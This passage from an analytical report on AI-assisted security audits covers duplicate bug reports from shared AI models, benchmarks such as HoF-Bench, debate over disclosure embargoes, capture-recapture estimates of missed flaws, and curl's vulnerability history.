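An audit that announces only its confirmed vulnerabilities leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret the number. Four AI-assisted searches of curl, which was already in wide use, show how much the starting number matters:

| Search | Findings presented to curl | What the team made of them |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroPath and AISLE, finished October 2025 | 809 potential issues | About 15 percent were real problems, which the team fixed |
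| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 "confirmed" vulnerabilities | 1 vulnerability, 1 bug, 3 documented limitations |
| Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June 2026 | 22 issues | 1 confirmed vulnerability by 12 June |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 claimed vulnerabilities | 5 vulnerabilities, 36 bugs, 4 mistaken findings |

The figures for October 2025 come from Stenberg, who thought at the time that the team had made most of the easy fixes and that returns were diminishing. The table can't be used to rank the tools, because each search examined code from which earlier searches had removed flaws, the first row counts every kind of problem, and the team raised its standard for vulnerabilities before the last search. The middle column is still needed to see that one vulnerability came out of 5 claims in May and one out of 22 issues in June.

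A team should publish the number of raw reports, the number left after merging duplicates, the number accepted at each severity level and the number repaired and retested. It should also publish how many reports remained unread and how many hours the reviewers spent. curl provides several of these figures for the OSS Scanner batch. Of the 41 real problems, 11 were still waiting for a repair about two weeks after the email arrived. The project hasn't published the hours, so outsiders can't calculate the review time per confirmed vulnerability.

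Suppose two audits each confirm forty vulnerabilities, but reviewers read all 300 reports in the first and only 600 of 1,000 in the second. If one in fifty of the 400 unread reports describes a new flaw, volunteers have already found eight vulnerabilities that the second team doesn't know about. Reading more of those reports may be a better use of that team's time than recruiting more volunteers.

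Publishing reports also lets outsiders check the reviewers, who may dismiss an inconvenient report to protect a release date. The curl project eventually publishes every report, valid or not, along with the discussion. A platform team could do the same after releasing its fixes, removing personal data and any details that would still help an attacker.

Many bug trackers let a reviewer close a duplicate report without recording who sent it and when. A flaw that thirty people reported would then look the same in the final list as one that a single person found on the last day. When merging duplicates, the team should keep each finder's name, the date of their report and the tools they used. The tools matter because thirty reports may reflect thirty separate discoveries or one AI model that thirty people happened to run.

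## When the auditors use the same AI models

The formula for a crowd's finds assumes that each person has an independent chance of noticing a flaw. If a hundred volunteers all run the same AI model on a program, those chances are correlated, so most of the volunteers will report the flaws that the model recognises and miss the rest.

Suppose a program has twenty flaws. A model can recognise ten of them, and each run finds each of these with a probability of 0.5. It never finds the other ten. A volunteer who runs the model once therefore finds five flaws on average. A volunteer who works without it has a 0.25 chance of finding each of the twenty flaws, and so also finds five. As more people join, the two crowds send equally many correct reports but find very different numbers of flaws:

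| Volunteers | Correct reports | Different flaws found with one shared model | Different flaws found independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 15 | 8.8 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 50 | 10.0 | 18.9 |
| 100 | 500 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

With the shared model, the last ninety volunteers add 450 correct reports but practically no new flaws. Reviewers would spend 225 hours on those reports, at half an hour each. A second model would help more than extra people. If it detected six of the flaws the first model detects and four others, five volunteers with each model would find almost fourteen flaws.

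### What ten models found in the same code

With real models, the line between flaws they can and can't find is less clear. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the results of different runs and models overlap. It used 95 published vulnerabilities that an AI system from the researchers' company, AISLE, had found in eight open-source projects already in use, including curl and the encryption library OpenSSL. The researchers gave ten models an old version of each project, with the flaws still in it, and told them which one to seven files to examine for each flaw, but didn't describe the flaw or its fix.

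Five of the ten models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and five were small commercial ones. None was among the strongest models available. Each model made four passes over every task with a short briefing about the program ("context") and four without, for a total of 7,600 runs. A larger model judged the results and counted a flaw as found only if a report identified the same code path, cause, attack condition and impact.

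The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws in four passes. On average, one pass found 68 percent of the flaws that the same model found in four passes. Two people who each run the same model once will therefore get somewhat different results, but three more passes together add fewer than half as many flaws as the first pass finds.

| Passes | Flaws found (of 95) |
|---|---|
| Four by the best model | 65 |
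| One by each of the four leading models | 68 on average |
| Twelve, split across three inexpensive models | 70 |
| All forty with context, by ten models | 84 |

Mixing four models turned up only three more flaws than repeating the best one. But a team that doesn't know in advance which model is best would find about eight more flaws, on average, by using all four than by picking one and repeating it. With context, the four leading models found 65, 62, 58 and 56 flaws in four passes each, an average of 60. Mixing can also save money. The twelve passes by inexpensive models cost $66, compared with $128 for four passes by the best model.

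With context, all ten models found the same 21 flaws, and all ten missed another 11. If volunteers were spread across the ten models, they could all report the same 21 flaws, and nobody would report the 11. Of the 21 flaws, 18 were in programs written in JavaScript or PHP, two languages common in web software. Nine of the 11 were in C, which programmers use for operating systems and other basic software. The median model found 81 percent of the JavaScript flaws, 63 percent of the PHP flaws and 31 percent of the C flaws.

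The difference between languages persisted for similar mistakes. Among flaws in logins and permissions, an average of 8.1 models found each JavaScript flaw, but only 3.0 found each C flaw. Simecek and colleagues speculated that this was because the web programs' code for separating trusted from untrusted users was usually in the files the models received, whereas the C flaws often depended on information that built up over many function calls. A team whose platform is mostly JavaScript should probably expect many duplicate reports from AI-assisted volunteers.

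The researchers also fitted a statistical model that accounted for each scanner's strength and each flaw's difficulty. Even then, repeated runs agreed with one another more often than independent runs would. Treating each run as independent would therefore overstate how much repetition adds.

An AI system had already found all 95 flaws in the benchmark, so it leaves out any that only people would notice, and a model would probably miss a larger share in an ordinary program. The researchers also supplied the relevant files, so the models did not have to search for them. In a whole platform, volunteers might direct the same model to different places, or they might all follow its advice and neglect the same ones. The flaws were public, so some models may have been trained on them. AISLE sells AI scanning and benefits if customers believe that a good system built around cheap models works well,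 though the team published its data so that others can check the selection and scoring.

### Blind spots that different models share

In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) ran a smaller test in May with much less success. They chose six flaws that public evidence links to Anthropic's Mythos model, in the operating systems OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Linux and the video software FFmpeg. They gave three models the right file and three attempts at each flaw. Only 6 of the 54 attempts found the target.

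GPT-5.5 made five of the six finds. It found a FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts and an FFmpeg flaw in two. The second model found only that FreeBSD flaw, in one attempt, and the third found nothing. No model found any of the other four flaws when it was looking for them, though GPT-5.5 came across one while examining the same file for a different flaw. The paper calls the second model Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists is dated May 2025, so the result may reflect an older model.

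The two tests' results are closer when only C code is compared. All six Mythos-linked flaws were in C code, and GPT-5.5 found two of them, or 33 percent. The median model in HoF-Bench found 31 percent of the flaws in C. Six flaws are too few for a reliable rate, and the tests used different models and numbers of attempts. But both results suggest that a model often misses a flaw in complex systems code even when given the right file.

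When the models in the Mythos-linked test failed, they usually reported something else in the file that looked like a plausible flaw. For example, the OpenBSD flaw involved the ranges of data that a computer had acknowledged, but the models flagged other parts of the network code. People who use the same model may therefore make the same mistakes as well as find the same flaws, and reviewers could receive many copies of the same wrong report.

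Stronger models don't remove the shared blind spots. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 265 past code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. They asked eight leading models to review each change as if developers hadn't yet accepted it, which is closer to a pre-release audit than most of the evidence. Each model found between 32.5 and 78.1 percent of the flaws, and the best four each found about three-quarters.

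All eight models missed the same 23 flaws. If their misses had been unrelated, the expected number would have been less than one. In 68 percent of individual misses, the model reported something in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. Directing more volunteers with the same tools to those files might therefore not help.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) provides more encouraging evidence for mixing models. It reports scans of a program codenamed Conduit, which passes requests from other software to language models and so resembles part of an agent platform. Conduit was already in use, but its flaws weren't public. Together, 24 combinations of a model and the software that runs it found 265 confirmed flaws. The best combination found 160 in two runs, and 38 of the flaws were each found by only one model. These totals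 leave out flaws that every model missed, so they can't show how large the shared blind spot was.

### Duplicates on the Linux security list

The clearest accounts of shared tools producing duplicate reports come from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the kernel's security reports, said in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that the private security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. By April 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct. Duplicates, which Tarreau said had never happened before, were arriving daily.

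In May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds called the Linux security mailing list almost unmanageable because of "different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026). The maintainers spent their time forwarding reports or explaining that they had fixed a problem weeks before. People who report to a private list can't see what others have already sent, as Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* notes.

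Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, gives a rough figure of one duplicate a day during a week around the start of May, with some bugs reported three times. If the list was still receiving five to ten reports a day, only about 10 to 20 percent were duplicates. But the kernel is enormous, and users of the same model can examine very different parts of it. A hundred volunteers testing one frozen platform have less room to spread out, so their share of duplicates should be higher.

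People also found the same flaws as each other before they had these tools. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated that 12.7 percent of the vulnerabilities in its data had been rediscovered, ranging from 10.8 percent for Chrome to 21.9 percent for Android. That figure is a share of vulnerabilities over several years, whereas the kernel figure is a share of reports in one week, so comparing them can't show whether duplication has increased. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Greg KH, 2026), another kernel maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, reported that different groups were sending the same issue within just the few days it took to accept a fix.

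Nobody has published a breakdown of these duplicates by model, so the maintainers are inferring that shared tools play a role. Tarreau tested this idea informally by asking a model running on a local computer to search the kernel's networking code for one type of bug. Without any hint, the model found a bug that somebody had recently published.

Most projects may not have this problem yet. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 public bug reports from 101 open-source projects, covering ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities. The share that involved AI rose from 0.7 percent in 2024 to 8.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. In most of the AI-involved reports, AI helped someone describe or diagnose a problem they had already noticed. Reports of bugs that AI discovered rose from 23 in 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026.

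The researchers counted how often maintainers checked for duplicates, but didn't measure duplicates from shared models. After adjusting for project and date, they found no significant difference in these checks between AI-discovered reports and those with no known AI involvement. This is weak evidence that shared models cause few duplicates. The 372 AI-discovered reports average fewer than four per project, too few to produce many duplicates. Maintainers also replied to fewer than a fifth of AI-discovered reports, and a maintainer who never replies leaves no record of a duplicate check. Security reports sent through private channels, like most of those on the kernel's list, wouldn't appear in public data.

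### Why secrecy periods are losing their point

The secrecy period, or embargo, in coordinated disclosure works best if nobody else is likely to find the flaw before the fix is ready. If one run of a common model has a 20 percent chance of revealing the flaw, and ten attackers each run the model once, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 89 percent if the runs are independent. The chance is lower if the runs tend to succeed or fail together, but it can still be high for a flaw that the model detects easily.

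In the same discussion as Kroah-Hartman, Tarreau (2026) argued that embargoes now work against security, because users stay exposed while developers wait. Tarreau prefers to release a fix promptly and leave unnecessary details out of its description. In a similar comment quoted by Elektroniktidningen, Tarreau calls embargoes pointless for flaws that widely available tools can find, since someone else may publish them the next day.

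The Linux kernel's developers have made this view a rule. The kernel documentation's *Security bugs* tells people who used AI to find a bug to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. It still tells them to keep the reproducer private and say only that they have one, so that maintainers can ask for it.

Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, gave practical reasons for openness in that discussion. Managing so many reports in private was causing accidental leaks, and publishing them would let more people help with repairs. But some of Stanley's colleagues objected that AI services are slow and expensive. They argued that anyone can find any vulnerability with enough time and money, so a vulnerability isn't public knowledge just because an AI model found it.

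The objection is strongest when attackers don't know where to look. The twelve inexpensive passes in HoF-Bench cost about 70 cents per flaw, but the models already had the right files. A public report shows attackers where to look even if it omits the reproducer, so it can make the flaw much cheaper to find again. Whether openness is worthwhile depends on how soon others would have found the flaw anyway and how much faster the developers can fix it in public.

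If several volunteers report the same flaw within days and it also affects the current version, fixing it quickly matters more than keeping it secret for long. The usual embargo still makes sense for a flaw that one specialist found through unusual knowledge of the system, because such a flaw may well stay secret for longer.

### What makes users of one model differ

People who use the same model can get different results because they give it different instructions and tools. Yang and colleagues tested this by changing the software around a fixed model. With OpenAI's Codex Security, the share of flaws found fell by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code raised the share by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, at a higher cost.

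Galea Curmi and Wilde replaced a minimal prompt with a detailed one and added a map of how the program's functions call one another. They scored the results by the number and severity of the flaws found. The score rose by 86 percent for a small model, Gemma, by 36 percent for GLM-5.1 and by 20 percent for Composer-2.5, but by only 2 percent for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four. Careful preparation therefore seems to help weak models most. But two sets of results can get the same score with different flaws, so the small change for GPT-5.5 doesn't prove that all its users would find the same ones.

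Results also vary by chance. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran identical scans of JavaScript code five times and compared the models' findings with those of a conventional scanner sold by Snyk, their employer. Of Claude's findings, 134 of the 158 that matched the scanner's appeared in all five runs, while 80 of the 161 that didn't match appeared in only one. Some of the unmatched findings may be false alarms, but the pattern suggests that volunteers would send many duplicates of familiar flaws and some less predictable findings.

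A team can reproduce chance differences between runs by running the model again, without recruiting anyone, but it can't easily reproduce a volunteer's knowledge. Someone who knows that Telegram lets a new user claim an abandoned username can ask the model to find every place where OpenClaw trusts a username, while another volunteer with the same model might never think to ask. Tarreau likewise argued that a researcher's determination matters more than the strength of the model, because a persistent person can run a small model several times and help it dig further.

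These experiments varied the models, prompts and software but not the people. Asking many auditors to use the same model on the same program would show how much their own knowledge adds. Until somebody does this, a team can't tell whether a hundred users of one model would find as many vulnerabilities as five independent auditors or as many as fifty.

### Running the common models first

The team can avoid many of the duplicates by running the common models itself before inviting volunteers. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which supports open-source projects such as Kubernetes, recommends that maintainers scan their own code with widely available models instead of waiting for access to the most advanced ones. They should first write down what counts as a vulnerability. They can then ask an agent to list the files most likely to contain one, search each file in turn, and write demonstrations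 for the most serious findings.

For a volunteer audit, the team should run several models, repeat the scans a few times, and review the combined findings. It can then fix the confirmed flaws before freezing the release candidate, or give volunteers a list of them and offer no credit for reporting them again, much as Code4rena did with its own AI tool's results. Reviewing the findings still takes work, since the models in HoF-Bench produced three to four different findings for every flaw they found on the benchmark's list. But the team reviews each finding once, instead of receiving it from dozens of people.

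In the example with twenty flaws, ten runs by the team would find nearly all of the ten flaws that the model recognises. Volunteers could then concentrate on the other ten. Even if each volunteer had only a 2 percent chance of finding each of these, a hundred independent volunteers would find almost nine on average, but they would find none of them if they all ran the same model again.

The benchmarks offer some guidance on what to ask people for. Yang and colleagues describe a Firefox flaw that let a compromised part of the browser escape its sandbox. To notice it, a reviewer had to combine knowledge of how the browser's parts communicate, which parts trust each other, and how Windows controls access to resources. Similar flaws in an agent platform could involve a chat service's rules, an unusual configuration, or two plugins that are safe only when used separately. Volunteers who know these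 systems can test for such flaws on a running copy of the platform, with or without a model's help.

Volunteers without such knowledge can still contribute. In Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, Torvalds advises people who find bugs with AI to read the documentation, write a patch and add something to what the tool produced. Beginners could do the same for bugs the team finds with AI.

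If a stronger model comes out during the audit, the team should use it to scan the release candidate again before deciding whether to ship, and leave enough time to review the results.

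## Estimating what the auditors missed

Duplicate reports take up a lot of reviewers' time, but they are also the best evidence a team has about the flaws that nobody reported. If two groups search the same program separately and find mostly different flaws, many others are probably still hidden. More than a few often remain even when both groups find mostly the same ones.

### The basic formula

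Biologists estimate animal populations by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many animals in a second catch carry marks. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) describes how software engineers adapted this method, called capture-recapture. Each auditor's finds count as a catch, and a flaw that a second auditor also finds counts as a recaptured animal.

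If one team finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m flaws are on both lists, the Lincoln-Petersen formula estimates the total number N:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

For example, if two teams each find 30 flaws and 20 of these are the same, the second team found two-thirds of the first team's flaws. If it also found two-thirds of all the flaws, its 30 are two-thirds of a total of 45. The teams found 40 different flaws between them, so five should remain unfound.

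For the formula to work, the program must stay the same, as a frozen release candidate does. The formula also assumes that the teams search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find.

The last assumption fails badly in the program with forty easy flaws (p = 0.2) and ten hard ones (p = 0.005). Two independent teams of ten would each find about 36.2 flaws, with 31.9 in common. The formula would then estimate a total of 41.1. Together the teams would have found about 40.5 different flaws, so the estimate implies that less than one remains, but about 9.5 do.

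The error arises because nearly all the flaws both teams found were easy to find. The second team found 88 percent of the first team's flaws, and the formula applies that rate to the whole program, but the team found only 5 percent of the hard flaws. Larger teams don't correct this. Two teams of a hundred would miss 3.7 flaws, but the formula would estimate 0.1.

*Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* (Thelin, Petersson and Runeson, 2002) recommends reporting a range instead of a single number. A range shows how much chance could have changed the result, but it doesn't correct for a false assumption. In this example, the range would probably be narrow and centered on the wrong total.

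Dependence between the teams can make the estimate too low or too high. If both use the same AI model, they find more flaws in common, which lowers the estimate. In the earlier program with twenty flaws, of which the shared model recognised ten, two teams of ten volunteers would produce almost identical lists. The formula would give a total of ten, as if no flaws were left to find. If the organisers instead assign the teams to different components, or let one team read the other's reports, the lists overlap little and the estimate is far too high. For two teams that each find 30 flaws, with three in common, the formula would give a total of 300.

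### Using the rarest finds

Other methods use the flaws that only one or two auditors found. Anne Chao, a statistician, developed one for animals that aren't equally easy to catch, in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability* (1987). If f₁ is the number of flaws that exactly one auditor found and f₂ the number that exactly two found, the estimated number left is:

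f₁² / (2 × f₂)

A second method, the jackknife, in its simplest version adds roughly one undiscovered flaw for each flaw that only one auditor found. The table applies all three methods to the average results for the fifty-flaw program:

| Auditors | Flaws found | Flaws really left | Lincoln-Petersen (two equal teams) | Chao | Simplest jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40.5 | 9.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
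| 50 | 42.2 | 7.8 | Less than 0.1 | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 46.3 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

After twenty auditors, most of the flaws with only one or two finders are still easy ones, so Chao's estimate is almost as poor as the basic formula's. After two hundred, about forty people have found each easy flaw, and only hard flaws have just one or two finders. Chao's method works at that point because it ignores the easy flaws. The jackknife is right at two hundred only by coincidence. After five hundred auditors, its estimate would be 2.0 remaining flaws, when the true figure was 0.8.

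A real audit produces whole numbers, and when they are small, luck can change the estimate a lot. With fifty auditors, there is a 75 percent chance that no flaw has exactly two finders, in which case Chao's formula would divide by zero. With two hundred, a team might see four flaws with one finder and one with two, which gives an estimate of eight missed flaws. Three flaws of each kind would give 1.5. If the hard flaws also differ in difficulty, Chao's estimate tends to be too low, so a team should treat it as a rough minimum.

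Another correction is to sort the flaws into groups of similar difficulty and estimate each group separately. Two teams of a hundred would each find about 3.9 of the hard flaws, with 1.6 in common, and the basic formula, applied to that group alone, correctly gives ten. But two teams of ten would probably find no hard flaw in common, so the formula would give no estimate. A correction helps only once auditors start to find the hard flaws repeatedly.

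### The chance that the next find is new

A team deciding whether to continue the audit can also use the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It approximates the chance that the next correct report will describe a new flaw. To calculate it, the team divides the number of flaws found exactly once by the total number of correct reports, including duplicates.

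On average, twenty auditors of the fifty-flaw program would send 161 correct reports, and 3.2 flaws would have only one finder. Dividing 3.2 by 161 gives an estimate of 2.0 percent for the share of further correct reports that would describe new flaws, close to the true figure of 1.7 percent. The other 98 percent or so would be duplicates, although almost a fifth of the flaws would still be undiscovered.

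The Good-Turing estimate is a good reason to stop recruiting the same kind of auditor, but not a reason to think the program is safe. It applies to the next report from someone like the previous auditors, and an attacker may know the obscure message format that none of them knew.

### Trials on software inspections

Researchers have tested these methods mainly on inspections, in which several people read a document separately and look for mistakes. In an early application, Eick and colleagues asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors said yes. This is weak support, because inspectors who overlook the same mistakes will also find a low estimate plausible.

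Briand and colleagues used documents whose defects were already known. Software professionals at a NASA centre inspected four requirements documents, which state what a program should do, in two versions each. One described a cash machine and contained 29 defects in 17 pages. The researchers tried every combination of two, three or more inspectors and compared the estimates with the known number of defects.

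The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no method was accurate enough to use. Even the jackknife, the best choice for three inspectors, had a median error above 27 percent. With four or five inspectors, the methods that allow for unequal difficulty had median errors of 5 to 16 percent. Chao's estimates were generally closest to the truth, but a few were extreme, and the worst estimate in the study was about four times the true number. With five inspectors, Chao's estimate could not be computed about 5 percent of the time, because no defect was found by exactly two inspectors. The researchers therefore concluded that the jackknife was the best choice for both four and five inspectors.

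These errors probably understate the problem for a security audit. The comparison counted only defects that someone eventually found, so if everyone missed some, the estimates were even further below the true total. Vulnerabilities may also vary more in how hard they are to find than mistakes in a 17-page document. Allowing for differences between inspectors added little in this study, but the inspectors were experienced professionals, and volunteers probably differ more.

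Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the usual assumptions produce estimates that are too low. They grouped the mistakes, for example by separating those that only one person found from the rest, and concluded that this improved the results. But they tested the method on a text with spelling and grammar mistakes, so it is uncertain how well it works for security flaws.

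There are limits to how well a team can correct an estimate using its errors in past audits. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) tried adjusting estimates by their errors in other inspections and found that the approach has theoretical limits, which the data confirmed. So a team that underestimated the total by 20 percent in one audit can't simply add 20 percent to its next estimate.

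### A different kind of search

The basic formula gives the right answer if at least one of two independent searches is equally likely to find every flaw. This is a good reason to bring in a few fresh experts after the crowd has finished. If five experts each had a 0.2 chance of finding any given flaw in the fifty-flaw program, easy or hard, together they would find about 33.6 flaws, fewer than the 40.5 that twenty volunteers found. About 27.2 flaws would be found by both groups, and the formula would then give the correct total of 50.

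Real experts will probably still find easy flaws more readily than hard ones, but the estimate improves as long as this gap is smaller than the crowd's. The experts have to search the same frozen build without seeing the crowd's reports. Trail of Bits' later review of OpenClaw can't be used for this because the code had changed by then. Experts can also have blind spots, particularly if they use the same AI models as the volunteers.

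A team can also plant flaws. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this in 1972, according to Briand and colleagues. If auditors find eight of ten planted flaws, the team assumes they found 80 percent of the real ones too. This works only if planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones, and critics argued that planted ones are usually much easier. If all ten planted flaws in the fifty-flaw program were easy, twenty auditors would find nearly all of them, and the team would again conclude that less than one real flaw was left. Planting eight easy flaws and two hard ones would give the right answer on average, but the team would have to know the mix of real flaws beforehand.

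Planted flaws are more useful for checking whether anyone has examined a particular component. A team could restore an old vulnerability that took a specialist to find and see whether any auditor reports it. If nobody does, the component may not have been examined closely enough. A report doesn't prove that it was, because an AI model may have learned about the flaw from a public description. The team should tell auditors beforehand that the build may contain planted flaws, give full credit for finding them, and remove them all before release.

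### Signs of a slowdown

Even without a formula, a team can track how much work each new find takes. If each auditor in the fifty-flaw program works for 20 hours, finding a new flaw takes about 22 hours of searching after ten auditors, 145 hours after twenty and 510 hours after fifty. The sharp rise shows that the easy flaws are running out. If the program had no hard flaws, finding a new one after fifty auditors would take about 175,000 hours, so a few late finds suggest that hard flaws exist. The search time per flaw can fall again when someone brings a better tool or turns to a neglected component.

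Reports per week are a much poorer measure, because they depend on how many people are searching and how willing they are to report. In July 2026, when the curl project refused vulnerability reports, it received practically none. *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* notes that other security teams Stenberg belonged to saw no real slowdown that month. The drop in reports was not evidence of how many flaws curl had. In a volunteer audit, reports may dwindle just because people have gone back to their jobs.

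The share of flaws with a single finder is also ambiguous. In the fifty-flaw program, it is 8 percent after both twenty and two hundred auditors, although 9.5 flaws are left in the first case and 3.7 in the second. The same share can come from easy flaws that the crowd has only begun to find or from hard flaws that it will rarely find twice. Program rules can also distort the share. Auditors who can see existing reports won't send duplicates, so every flaw will seem to have one finder. Limits on the number of reports can also hide duplicates, as in Code4rena's contests.

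The most direct check comes after release, when other people search the same code. If an audit confirmed forty flaws and outsiders report ten more from the audited build within six months, the audit found at most 80 percent of that build's flaws. The team must exclude flaws that later changes introduced, and should count separately those that appear only under conditions the auditors couldn't test. A low count is reassuring only if many people have looked, and it may still rise, since serious flaws can go unnoticed for decades.

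### What curl's records show

Since 2000, the curl project has published the severity of each flaw and the versions it affected. These records cover released software, but they show how easily a team can mistake a lull in discoveries for a sign that no flaws remain. The project published 21 flaws in 2022, 18 in 2023 and 11 in 2024. That decline fits Stenberg's suggestion in January 2026, in *Tag Archives*, that bounty hunters had found the "low hanging fruit" in the early years.

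In March, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*, added that three leading AI analysers seemed to have reported most of the problems they could find in the existing code. That week's release came with four vulnerabilities, late April's with eight, June's with a record 18 and October's with 22. AISLE, one of the three companies Stenberg had named, reported six of June's 18.

The severity of curl's flaws suggests more progress. Stenberg observed in October that "New findings tend to be less serious". None of the 36 flaws published in 2016 and 2017 had a low rating, compared with 19 of the 29 published in 2023 and 2024. Some of this shift is probably a change in how the team rates or publishes flaws. Low ratings jumped from one of the 72 flaws published before 2018 to six of the twelve published in 2018, which is too abrupt to be explained by changes in the software.

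Leaving out the low-rated flaws removes much of this problem. Among the flaws on curl's list rated medium or above, 40 of the 82 published up to 2019 were high or critical, compared with two of the 41 published from 2020 to January 2026. The bar for a high rating may have risen too, but the drop is large enough to suggest that severe flaws in curl have become rarer. The bounty can't explain most of the drop, because auditors had reported nearly all the severe flaws before it started in April 2019.

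A third severe flaw followed in October 2026. All three were less than four years old when curl disclosed them, and the latest had entered the code in early 2025. Three cases are too few to show a pattern, but they fit the idea that new code should be searched most closely, even in a program that experts have examined for decades.

Stenberg (2026), in *Approaching zero bugs?*, proposed age as another test. If tools had found nearly all the old flaws, the new reports should concern only recent mistakes. To measure this, Stenberg searches curl's history for the exact change that introduced each flaw. The figures have barely moved:

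| Date | Median age of curl's flaws | Average age |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2,583 days, just over seven years | Not given |
| July 2025 | About six years | About eight years |
| May 2026 | Seven years | Eight years |
| June 2026 | Over six years | Over eight years |

The first row comes from *A twenty-five years old curl bug* (2024), the second from *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025) and the last two from Stenberg's weekly letters of 8 May 2026 and 26 June 2026. In the June letter, Stenberg wrote that a serious drop in the age of new finds would signal the end of the surge, and that no such drop had happened yet. The June release included the oldest flaw so far, dating from March 2001.

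The table covers all the flaws ever found in curl, so its figures would change slowly even if every newly found flaw had been introduced recently. Plotting the ages for each release separately would show a change sooner. Age is also of little use for a young program. OpenClaw was first released in November 2025, so even a flaw present from the beginning would be new by curl's standards. Its maintainers could instead check whether auditors are still finding flaws in code that hasn't changed since the previous audit.

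curl's trend towards less serious flaws isn't typical of software in general. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined more than 300,000 public vulnerability records. The share rated high or critical rose from 46 percent in 2025 to 56 percent between July and October 2026. Where the researchers could date the code, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. They saw no sign that the supply was running out. They knew the age of most flaws in the Linux kernel but of only 2 to 3 percent of the others, so the result covers a small part of all software.

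Earlier studies that Lbath and colleagues cite differ on whether software ever runs out of flaws to find. One found no clear sign that flaws were running out in mature software, while another found that the OpenBSD operating system had fewer flaws to report after years of audits.

### Has AI emptied the hard tail?

In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Ondrej Vlcek of AISLE argues that AI has made many more flaws easy to find but has not exhausted the hard ones. Vlcek points to the prices that brokers pay for secret ways to break into smartphones. The top price rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and is now $7 million to $9 million. Vlcek reasons that these prices should have fallen if AI had made all flaws easy to find. Each better tool makes some hard flaws easy to find and reveals others that could not be found before.

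AISLE sells AI scanning, and the article ends with an offer to audit the reader's code, so the company benefits if customers believe that ordinary models miss the most valuable flaws. The prices are also indirect evidence. They may have risen because better phone defences force attackers to combine more flaws, or because buyers have more money. A phone hardened for years also differs greatly from an AI platform about to be released for the first time.

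Vlcek also reports, without giving figures, that different scanning systems produce lists that barely overlap when they search the same code. By capture-recapture reasoning, so little overlap could mean that a very large number of flaws remain undiscovered, but false alarms can have the same effect. If two scanners each report 30 flaws and share three, the formula gives a total of 300. If 20 of each scanner's reports are false alarms and the three shared ones are real, the estimate should be 10 × 10 / 3, or about 33. Overlap can also be substantial. In HoF-Bench, by AISLE's own researchers, all ten models found the same 21 flaws.

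The broader argument still fits curl's recent history, in which a record number of finds came shortly after the easy flaws had supposedly run out. Vlcek adds that some of the most damaging flaws of the past decade were technically ordinary. A flaw can be hard to find simply because nobody thinks to look in the right place.

### Ruling out a kind of flaw

All these estimates try to infer what a search missed. A formal proof can instead show that a certain kind of flaw doesn't exist. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must never do, and then a mathematical proof that the code satisfies it. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that an AI model can write such proofs despite its tendency to make things up, because a small, separately verified program checks each proof and rejects it if it is invalid.

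In October 2026, Anthropic described a large verification project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Its model Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs. Lbath and colleagues describe the results as proofs that 239 entry points, the places where a test program feeds data into a library, can't crash on inputs up to a set size. Within those limits, the proofs rule out even the crashes that would be hardest to find, which a crowd couldn't do even after years of searching.

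But the proofs don't cover larger inputs or other kinds of mistake. The curl developers estimate that a memory-safe language, which prevents many crashes and memory errors, would have avoided 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities they confirmed in 2026 up to mid-November. A platform written in JavaScript, which is already memory-safe, would gain even less from such proofs and mainly need proofs about permissions.

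The specification can also be wrong. Even with a valid proof that OpenClaw followed its original rule for Nextcloud Talk, a stranger could have got in by changing their display name. Lbath and colleagues also note that verified systems have failed mostly where they connect to unverified software, and an agent platform has many such connections. Proofs can therefore rule out some kinds of flaw, but auditors still have to check whether the rules make sense.

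### Records an organiser should keep

Most of these estimates become impossible if the organisers keep only a list of confirmed flaws. They need to decide what to record before the audit begins:

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every correct report, including duplicates, with its author and date | The overlap formulas and the Good-Turing estimate depend on how many people found each flaw |
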